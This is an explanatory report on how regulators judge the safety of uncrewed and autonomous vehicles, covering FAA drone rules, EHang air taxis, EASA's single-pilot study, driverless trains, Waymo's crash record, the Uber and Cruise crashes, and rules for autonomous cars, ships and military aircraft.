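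Companies have needed individual permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. The FAA issued several exemptions in 2023, and it has certified seven drone operators under Part 135, the rules for small commercial air carriers. Case-by-case approval let the agency learn from a few operators, but it is slow for a company that wants to make deliveries in hundreds of towns.

Part 108, which the FAA proposed on 7 August 2025, would replace those individual approvals with standard requirements. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) says operators would have to train their staff, keep detailed records and protect their systems from cyberattack. Some staff would also need government security checks. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, operations that need a certificate would fall into grades based on population density, much as in SORA.

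The most disputed part of the proposal is about which aircraft must give way. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would still have to give way:

- to an aircraft that broadcasts its position;
- in the controlled airspace around busier airports (classes B and C);
- to an aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
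- over the most densely populated areas.

This would make detect-and-avoid much easier to build, because in many places the drone would only have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. But it would make the pilot of a light aircraft without ADS-B Out responsible for avoiding a drone that is very hard to see, and assigning blame this way can leave a collision just as likely. From a kilometre away, a 1-metre drone looks as wide as a millimetre does from a metre away, and at the speeds in the earlier example the pilot would have about 12 seconds before a collision.

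More than half of the original comments on the FAA's Part 108 drone rule addressed right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The FAA asked for more comments on this in January 2026, including on portable devices that would let light aircraft broadcast their positions cheaply. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the transport department's chief of staff says the rule was delayed partly because the government did not want to tie it to one technology. Drone companies had pressed for speed because investors want to know what the rules will be.

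The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final Part 108 rule since 10 July 2026, and Congress gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* also reports that the GAO, the congressional watchdog, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

### Converting cargo aircraft

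Some companies are adapting existing cargo aircraft so that a person can supervise them from the ground. The American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan with nobody on board in 2023. Such test flights show that the equipment works, but companies still need permission for commercial service.

Carrying parcels instead of passengers removes the risk to people on board, but the aircraft remains dangerous to people below. A Caravan has a wingspan of about 16 metres, which would put it in the right-hand column of the SORA table. Over the farmland in the earlier example, it would be in class 6, three classes above the inspection drone. It also needs runways and shares airspace with passenger flights, so it can't avoid other traffic by staying low.

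A company that automates an existing aircraft can concentrate on what it adds, because the airframe and engine already have a safety record. But, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, new software on an established aircraft still needs a full analysis. A pilot also does jobs that nobody wrote down as requirements, such as noticing smoke or a vehicle that has strayed onto the runway. The company has to identify those jobs and find another way to do each of them.

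### Passenger flights without a pilot in China

In 2023 China's aviation authority certified the design of the EHang EH216-S, an electric aircraft with 16 rotors that carries two passengers and no pilot. EHang then obtained certificates for production and for the airworthiness of individual aircraft. In 2025 the authority issued operating certificates to the companies that would fly it in Guangzhou and Hefei.

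Even with all four certificates, the operators could not sell tickets to the public. In March 2026, EHang (2026) expected commercial flights to begin that month. They did not, and in August the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) reports that people could book a flight in a park in Hefei, but the service was still a trial and needed final approval.

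EHang (2026) attributes the slower approvals to an accident in late June involving a piloted light-sport aircraft. The accident was not evidence about the EH216-S, but it made regulators more cautious about all low-altitude flying. A good record may therefore not be enough to get approval if something goes wrong elsewhere in the industry.

The trials are also simpler than a taxi service. They have mostly used a single site, and in August the company was still internally testing its first route between two points. An operator flying passengers round a park can control the route and the landing place, whereas a city network would need many landing sites and a safe alternative for each route.

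By September 2026 EHang had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, according to an executive quoted in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). The company says its EH216 series has made nearly 100,000 safe flights across 23 countries. If none of those flights had a fatal accident, we could be 95% confident that the true fatal accident rate is below about one in 33,000 flights. With the Hefei flights alone, we could be equally confident only that it is below about one in 1,700. Airliners average one fatal crash in 2.5 to 3 million flights, so most of the evidence that the EH216-S is safe enough must still come from analysis of its design.

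Passengers at the two trial sites rated the service 4.94 out of 5 on average. They had chosen to fly, and they could learn almost nothing about the risk of a rare failure from an uneventful trip.

### The proposal for one pilot in an airliner

European rules require two pilots on any airliner with jet engines or more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. A more radical proposal, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

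Supporters of smaller crews point out that cockpits once held as many as five people, and that automation has already replaced the navigator, radio operator and flight engineer. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can rest. Letting one pilot fly the quietest part of the journey could reduce the need for extra pilots, lower costs and ease a pilot shortage. It would also extend an existing practice, since pilots may already take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit while a colleague flies.

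EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey of pilots and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. It concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe.

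One problem was detecting that the lone pilot had become ill or fallen asleep. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but an incapacitated pilot would wait an average of seven and a half minutes for the next check. A cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

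In one experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while a pilot was flying alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a two-pilot crew. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. Most participants in the other simulator experiment found it hard to stay out of decisions for a fixed recovery period. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

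A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one participant chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the other pilot returned. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the periods alone lasted 150 minutes and healthy pilots take a break after a little more than two hours on average.

Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test did not cover the hardest case. The experiment also had few participants.

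Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were planning, which limits what the study can show. The researchers found that existing evidence could not establish equal safety, but they did not rule it out. They also doubted the economic case, because they expected no savings unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

EASA paused its work on single-pilot flight operations in June 2025. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wanted more research and new technology first. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and warn of security threats. Dubois's *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* says Airbus's advanced automation projects may now remain in research for years.

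### Objections from pilots

Pilots' unions object that a second pilot provides protection when equipment fails or the workload suddenly rises. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* carries a statement from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations. IFALPA said the EASA study supported its concerns and that safety must not give way to commercial convenience, but accepted that the study was not a final verdict. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* reports that the European Cockpit Association also regards the idea as stalled only for now.

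Unions also have jobs to protect, which is a reason to examine their claims but not to dismiss them. The findings on sleep and cross-checking come from researchers outside the unions and matter whether or not pilots' jobs are at risk.

*Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) reports an online survey of 125 current, former and trainee pilots. About 81% rejected reduced crews. On a five-point scale, average acceptance was 2.12 for one pilot during cruise and 1.59 for one pilot throughout the flight.

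Pilots who trusted automation more were more likely to accept smaller crews, but the correlation of 0.32 suggests that trust accounts for only about 10% of the variation in acceptance. Worry about job loss was not significantly linked to acceptance, which is some evidence against the view that pilots object mainly to protect their careers. However, the survey questions did not measure this worry very consistently, and pilots may not admit to that motive. The survey also did not represent pilots worldwide, and many respondents were probably judging a cockpit they had never used.

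Pilots of other aircraft also have to share the sky with uncrewed ones. AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* describes a survey of 52 pilots at a flight school in Michigan, who averaged about 168 flight hours. The pilots considered two imaginary flights in a Cessna 172 in clear weather, one with remotely piloted aircraft in the area and one with autonomous aircraft. Their willingness to fly did not differ significantly between the two.

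Selim Ozyurek, the survey's author, called the result inconclusive, despite the headline that pilots were neutral. Some groups of pilots had only one to three members, and everyone saw the remotely piloted case first. The uncrewed aircraft also stayed in separate airspace in both cases, so the pilots may have cared little about who controlled it.

An earlier study of 380 American pilots did find a difference. Professional pilots were more willing to fly near highly automated air taxis with a pilot on board than near ones monitored remotely. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier study asked about shared airspace and about removing the pilot from the aircraft, while the Michigan survey compared two kinds of aircraft that both had nobody on board.

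### Why drones gained approval before airliners

The earlier formula for ground risk explains much of the order in which regulators have granted approvals, once it includes the people on board. If N people are on board and all die in a crash, the expected number of deaths per flight hour is

λ(N + AD).

The table shows how often each aircraft could crash without causing more than one expected death per million flight hours. It uses invented crash areas of 10 square metres for the drone and 10,000 for the cargo aircraft. For the air taxi and the airliner it counts only the people on board.

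| Aircraft | People at risk in a crash | Highest crash rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small drone over farmland | 0.0005 | 1 in 500 hours |
| Small drone over a town | 0.05 | 1 in 50,000 hours |
| Cargo aircraft over farmland | 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 hours |
| Air taxi with two passengers | 2 | 1 in 2 million hours |
| Airliner with 180 people | 180 | 1 in 180 million hours |

The airliner must be 360,000 times as reliable as the drone over farmland to meet the same target. It is also much harder to test. About 1,500 hours without a crash would show with 95% confidence that the drone meets its limit, and a few dozen drones could fly those hours in a week or two. The airliner would need 540 million crash-free hours. A developer can also crash small drones over an empty field and learn from the failures.

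An operator can further reduce the drone's risk by keeping it away from people, but an airliner's passengers are on board. An airliner with one fewer pilot must also match a crew arrangement that already works extremely well, whereas Garmin's emergency landing system only has to do better than having nobody able to fly the aircraft.

Even a low risk per flight hour can lead to deaths every year if drones fly enough hours. If delivery fleets flew 10 million hours a year and just met the target, they would kill about ten people a year. Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from the journey, but the people below a delivery drone may get nothing from it, so they could reasonably demand a stricter limit as the number of flights grows.

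## Driverless cars, trains and ships

Drones were first approved for use in places where they could hit few people. The surroundings of a train, car or ship also determine what its developer has to prove. Trains run on track that nobody else should enter, and some have driven themselves since the 1960s. Cars share the street with people who may move unpredictably, so a driverless car has to recognise them and respond in time. Ships usually have longer to react, but they may be far from help when something breaks.

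### Trains on closed track

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations. An operator in the cab closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train accelerated, kept to the permitted speed and stopped at the next platform. Coded electrical signals in the rails set the speed, so the equipment did not need a view of the track. If a train lost the signal, it braked.

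Lille's metro, which opened in 1983, runs without drivers. Walls along the platform edge, with doors that open only when a train is in place, keep passengers off the track. These walls replace one of a driver's jobs, watching for people in front of the train.

Railway engineers describe these arrangements with five grades of automation.

| Grade | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | The driver controls the train by sight |
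| 1 | The driver controls the train, and equipment can stop it if the driver makes a dangerous mistake |
| 2 | The train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab starts it and watches the track |
| 3 | The train has no driver in the cab, but an attendant on board handles the doors or emergencies |
| 4 | The train needs no staff on board |

The Victoria line is at grade 2 and Lille's metro is at grade 4. These grades are defined by which jobs remain for people, unlike the levels of autonomy that the Defense Science Board criticised.

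Signalling matters more than eyesight for heavy trains because they need so much distance to stop. A train travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). With illustrative braking rates and a speed of 20 metres per second, a metro train braking at 1 metre per second squared stops in 200 metres, while a loaded ore train braking at a fifth of that rate needs a kilometre. A driver or camera that spots an obstacle 300 metres ahead of the ore train can't prevent the collision, so the signalling has to keep the track clear well beyond what either can see.

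The mining company Rio Tinto applied this approach to its ore trains in Western Australia, which made their first loaded delivery without a driver in 2018. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise the trains. The line runs through sparsely populated country, but roads cross it and it has no tunnel walls or platform doors, so the safety argument has to cover level crossings and objects on the track as well as the signalling.

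Most driverless train operation is automation rather than autonomy by the definitions used for aircraft. Engineers must prove that the signalling never gives two trains the same stretch of track at once, and that a fault makes a train stop. They can do much of this with conventional software certification methods, because there are few enough situations to list.

### The safety case for a driverless car

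Nobody can list every situation a car might meet on a city street. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products such as driverless cars, therefore calls for a safety case. A developer might claim that its car is acceptably safe in a particular city, then divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For example, simulations, track tests and data from public roads could support a claim that the car yields to people who cross the road away from a crossing.

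UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it does not set a number of test miles or prescribe a kind of sensor. It also requires developers to monitor the car in service for signs that an assumption was wrong. If cars often brake late for pedestrians, for example, the safety case's claim about yielding needs attention even if nobody has been hurt. The standard's flexibility suits a changing technology, but it leaves developers to choose many of their own criteria for success.

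Every safety claim applies only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate, and a good record in one city may be weak evidence of safety in another. According to Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets it uses, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

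Developers usually begin with a trained safety driver at the wheel. They then remove the driver in a limited area and add harder places as evidence accumulates. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers. Developers can also scale back. *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, reports that the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites.

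### The Uber crash in Tempe

A safety driver protects the public only while paying attention. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 100 metres away, travelling at just over 40 miles per hour, and hard braking would have stopped it within about 30 metres.

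The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who crossed the road outside a marked crossing. When the software finally identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited another second before acting. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

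The NTSB found that the immediate cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, leaving the operator alone to monitor a system that usually worked.

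Uber later resumed testing with two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking active and removed the one-second delay. Auto GCAS also gives up some protection to avoid nuisance activations, but it backs up a trained pilot. Uber suppressed its software's emergency response when the software was driving and its only backup was a distracted person.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

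On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it chose to pull over, which is often the safest response to a minor collision but was dangerous in this case. The safety of a backup action depends on how accurately the system has assessed the situation, much as a monitor on an aircraft depends on its altimeter.

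California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise's staff had shown officials video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Cruise commissioned a review by outside lawyers, which found that staff had tried to show the full video but had connection problems, and that they did not tell officials about the dragging.

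In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) over incomplete crash reports. It then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

Cruise might have recovered from the collision alone, since another driver started it and engineers could correct the software. The company's incomplete account of the crash did more lasting damage because regulators rely on companies for much of their evidence. If a company leaves out the worst part of one crash, officials have reason to doubt its other reports.

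### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash record of any driverless car company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

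The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The 95% intervals come from a simple calculation that treats the human rate as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
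| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The largest improvement was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA, a method that does not require mileage data. Its results agree with Waymo's finding of especially large reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes, but the method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

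Waymo calculates human crash rates from police reports and official estimates of the miles people drive. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Since people do not report every crash, it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

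Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes may rise as police reports on recent crashes arrive, because it counts a crash as serious only once it has the report and marks cases without one as unknown. Its previous results, which covered 170.7 million miles to December 2025, also imply about three such crashes. That would mean none in the next 100 million miles, in which average drivers would have had about 20.

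Waymo's own staff developed most of the method for comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison covering 7.1 million miles, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended it to 56.7 million. Journals have reviewed both papers, and Waymo releases data that let outsiders repeat the calculations. Independent analysis is still valuable because Waymo chose which outcomes to feature and how to adjust the human rates.

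### Independent checks and criticisms

IIHS made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers first removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes. They judged which of the remaining 736 crashes, from all companies, a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a driver.

IIHS found that, over about 50 million miles, driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes and has a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76%. Results varied widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

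The study supports Waymo's main conclusion and shows that the size of the improvement depends on what counts as a crash. It also shows that federal data are incomplete, because companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the study, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that rate was high.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones. Waymo's lower accident rate might then be due more to automatic emergency braking than to driverless software. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo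 had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so newer cars explain little of the difference in claims.

The average driver is also a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose careful drivers have half as many injury crashes per mile as the average. A car with 82% fewer injury crashes than average would still have 64% fewer than a careful driver. Careful drivers' actual crash rate is unknown because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

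Empty cars complicate comparisons of injuries. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt, whereas an empty robotaxi that hits a pole may injure nobody. This probably lowers Waymo's injury figures, but it can't explain the whole difference. Crashes that set off airbags, which can deploy in an empty car, fell by a similar amount, and injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%.

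Time of day may bias the comparison too. People crash more often late at night, but the mileage data behind Waymo's main results are annual averages, so they cannot account for the difference. If robotaxis drive a larger share of their miles at night than other cars do, the existing comparison makes them look less safe than they are. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) describes two new studies intended to improve the match between robotaxis and other cars.

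Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that dashboards of combined figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's summary of his view. The same article reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 797 crashes in six months under the broad federal definition, which includes any physical contact. Most such crashes are minor, but a car that blocks a fire engine may cause serious harm without appearing in crash statistics.

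### Deaths are still too rare to compare

The record does not yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the 2013 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. That rate includes freeways and rural roads, so it is only a rough guide. A total of zero or one death over that distance could be partly luck. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that the company does not have enough miles to separate fatal crashes from other serious ones.

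Federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of the car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle, whose driver fled. Counting deaths regardless of blame avoids arguments about fault, but with so few cases a single crash like this can change the result.

Waymo would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is at least 80% below the national one. Its cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, they would need another five and a half years to reach 1.4 billion.

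Serious injuries can provide earlier evidence. If speeding, drink and inattention cause both serious injuries and deaths, a car that avoids them should reduce both. This is a reasonable expectation, but it depends on driverless cars not introducing new ways to kill people. Suppose a software fault killed one person every 200 million miles. That fault alone would kill people at nearly half the rate that human drivers do, yet there would be about a one in four chance that it killed no one in 271 million miles.

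A fault can spread quickly because a whole fleet runs much the same software. The crash record includes crashes involving earlier versions of that software, and an update could make the cars better or worse. Waymo accepts that its crash record does not establish whether the cars are safe enough. It decides that through its safety case before each release, then uses the record to check whether the process worked.

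### Three legal routes onto the road

Governments differ on how much of this evidence they want before a driverless car carries passengers. The table compares the position in the United States and Great Britain with the rules a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026.

| | United States | Great Britain | UN regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the car drives | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle, and some states require a permit | The government must authorise the vehicle | The manufacturer provides test evidence and an audited safety management system |
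| Standard of driving | No federal test of driving ability | At least that of a careful and competent human driver | At least that of a competent human driver |
| Afterwards | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Monitoring, enforcement and independent investigation | Continuous monitoring and recorded data |

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale, but it can investigate defects and seek a recall. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. IIHS says NHTSA designed this reporting requirement mainly to find defects, and that a 2025 amendment brought the damage threshold for reporting a crash closer to those for human drivers.

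Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires more of the decision about whether to trust a self-driving car to be made before deployment. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains that a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The act distinguishes cars that may need a person to take over for part of a journey from those that can complete the whole journey alone.

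The government has drafted ten safety principles to guide these decisions, including one that a car should drive itself only within its design limits. Parliament still had to approve the final version in October 2026, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The trade body supports the "careful and competent" standard, which it describes as materially higher than the average driver's. It also welcomes the decision to describe behaviour instead of setting numerical targets. That avoids false precision about rare crashes, but it gives officials more discretion, so manufacturers will find it harder to predict what evidence is enough.

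The full system is due in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply to run pilot services without a safety driver. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* describes several required approvals, including a special order for vehicles that can't meet existing construction rules and a permit to carry paying passengers. London's transport authority must also consent to services there, and its commissioner has said that no autonomous vehicle operating in Britain currently meets the city's requirements.

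Britain is also regulating what manufacturers tell drivers. In July 2026 the government laid rules before Parliament that reserve terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for vehicles with official approval. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that misleading names can lead drivers to stop watching the road. The rules are meant to prevent such misuse by changing what people believe about a car before they first drive it.

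The UN rules resemble the British system more than the American one. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and their simulations must meet credibility standards. Countries adopted identical rules under two agreements with different legal effects, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under a 1958 agreement, members can sell approved vehicles in one another's countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require members to accept one another's approvals.

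An official at the UN forum expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. China plans to base mandatory national standards on it, with more detailed requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The American approach let Waymo collect evidence from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which no trial before approval could have provided. It also let Uber test on public roads with weak safety management, and people in Tempe had no say in the testing. Britain's approach should catch more problems before approval if officials can judge a safety case well. Britain will still need crash data after approval, partly because American results may not apply to its narrower, busier streets.

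### Ships and the master ashore

At sea, there is often time for a person to help. Two ships 6 nautical miles apart and approaching at a combined 30 knots will meet in 12 minutes. Two cars 200 metres apart, each travelling towards the other at 25 metres per second, will meet in four seconds. A remote supervisor could realistically review a ship's plan in time, but not a car's.

Other parts of a seafarer's job are harder to automate. Under international collision rules, seafarers must keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing, and are expected to use judgement in situations the rules do not cover. A car with a fault can usually stop at the roadside, but a ship that loses power may drift towards rocks. If a fire starts with nobody on board, fixed equipment has to put it out.

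The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* says the code applies to cargo ships and has been available for voluntary use since 1 July. The code sets goals instead of prescribing equipment, and aims to make autonomous ships as safe as conventional ones. It covers navigation, radio links, cybersecurity, fire, search and rescue, and the centres from which people supervise ships remotely.

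Under the code, the master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when ashore. This gives regulators a person to hold to account, but it is useful only if the master can influence what happens. A master who has lost the link to the ship can't correct it, so the safety case has to cover what the ship will do on its own. *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) lists the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability for a machine's decisions among the unresolved issues that the IMO's earlier review identified.

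The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* shows how gradual the change has been. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, planned to sail it without a crew on a short coastal route. The ship entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board, so that people remained in charge while its autonomous systems were tested.

The wider industry has also become more cautious. Kei writes in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that attention has moved from fully uncrewed ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president at ABS, which inspects and classifies ships and so will help decide what counts as adequate evidence.

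The IMO plans to learn from the voluntary code before making it binding. It expects to set up a working group for this in December 2026, adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Few commercial ships sail without a crew yet, so regulators may have little operating experience to draw on by then. They could gather more by recording how autonomous systems perform on crewed ships, provided they also record each time the crew had to step in.

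## Uncrewed military aircraft

Armed forces have flown aircraft without crews for decades. People often call these aircraft autonomous, although the word covers three different arrangements. In remote piloting, a person on the ground flies the aircraft over a radio link. In automatic flight, people plan the route beforehand and the aircraft follows it, often from take-off to landing. In the third arrangement, a person gives the aircraft an objective, such as intercepting another aircraft, and its software chooses the tactics.

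If an unexpected aircraft appears, a remote pilot decides how to respond. An aircraft on a planned route carries on or follows an instruction someone wrote before take-off. Only an aircraft that chooses tactics selects its own response, so only it is autonomous in the strict sense.

| Aircraft | How it flies or flew | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Protector | A pilot on the ground controls it, with automatic take-off and landing | Remote piloting |
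| Global Hawk | It follows a programmed route that operators can change | Planned route |
| K-MAX | It carried cargo along a programmed route while an operator watched | Planned route |
| X-47B | It flew a programmed mission and landed on a moving ship | Planned route |
| MQ-28 | It carries out tasks that the crew of another aircraft assigns | Some choice of tactics, though how much is unclear |
| YFQ-42A | In early tests it carried out commands from an operator on the ground | Some choice of tactics, though how much is unclear |
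| YFQ-44A | It turned a fighter pilot's broad orders into manoeuvres | Choosing tactics, in simulated combat |

Headlines are a poor guide to these differences. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports on another American combat drone, but "fully autonomous" could mean either that the drone followed a planned route or that its software chose tactics.

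### Four early milestones

In August 2003 the FAA gave the US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, a national authorisation to cross civil airspace with much less notice than before. Global Hawk usually cruises at around 60,000 feet, far above airliners, so controllers mainly had to keep other traffic away while it climbed and descended. The authorisation showed that procedures could accommodate a large uncrewed aircraft in civil airspace, but not that the aircraft could find and avoid other traffic by itself.

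The US Marine Corps used two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to carry supplies in Afghanistan from December 2011 to 2014. They moved about 2,000 tonnes of cargo, much of which would otherwise have gone by road, where convoys risked ambushes and bombs. One helicopter crashed in June 2013 after it met a tailwind instead of the headwind its plan had assumed, and the load slung beneath it began to swing. Investigators concluded that the operators could have prevented the crash by stepping in earlier. The deployment showed that automatic flight could be useful in war but relied heavily on accurate forecasts and alert supervisors.

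On 10 July 2013 the US Navy's experimental X-47B jet landed on the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush. The ship and the aircraft exchanged precise position data, which let the X-47B follow the moving deck. It landed twice, but on another approach it detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield ashore. The diversion is arguably better evidence of trustworthiness than the landings, because it showed that the aircraft could detect when it was unfit for a carrier landing. Engineers had decided in advance which faults would make it divert, so the diversion was still automation.

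Britain's Protector is a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry weapons. The Royal Air Force flew its predecessor, Reaper, only overseas. In 2025 Britain's Military Aviation Authority certified Protector's design, including for flight over populated areas. Protector carries detect-and-avoid equipment so that it can share airspace with civil traffic. Its certificate is a milestone for uncrewed aircraft but weak evidence about autonomy, because a pilot still makes the decisions.

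### How the Collaborative Combat Aircraft works

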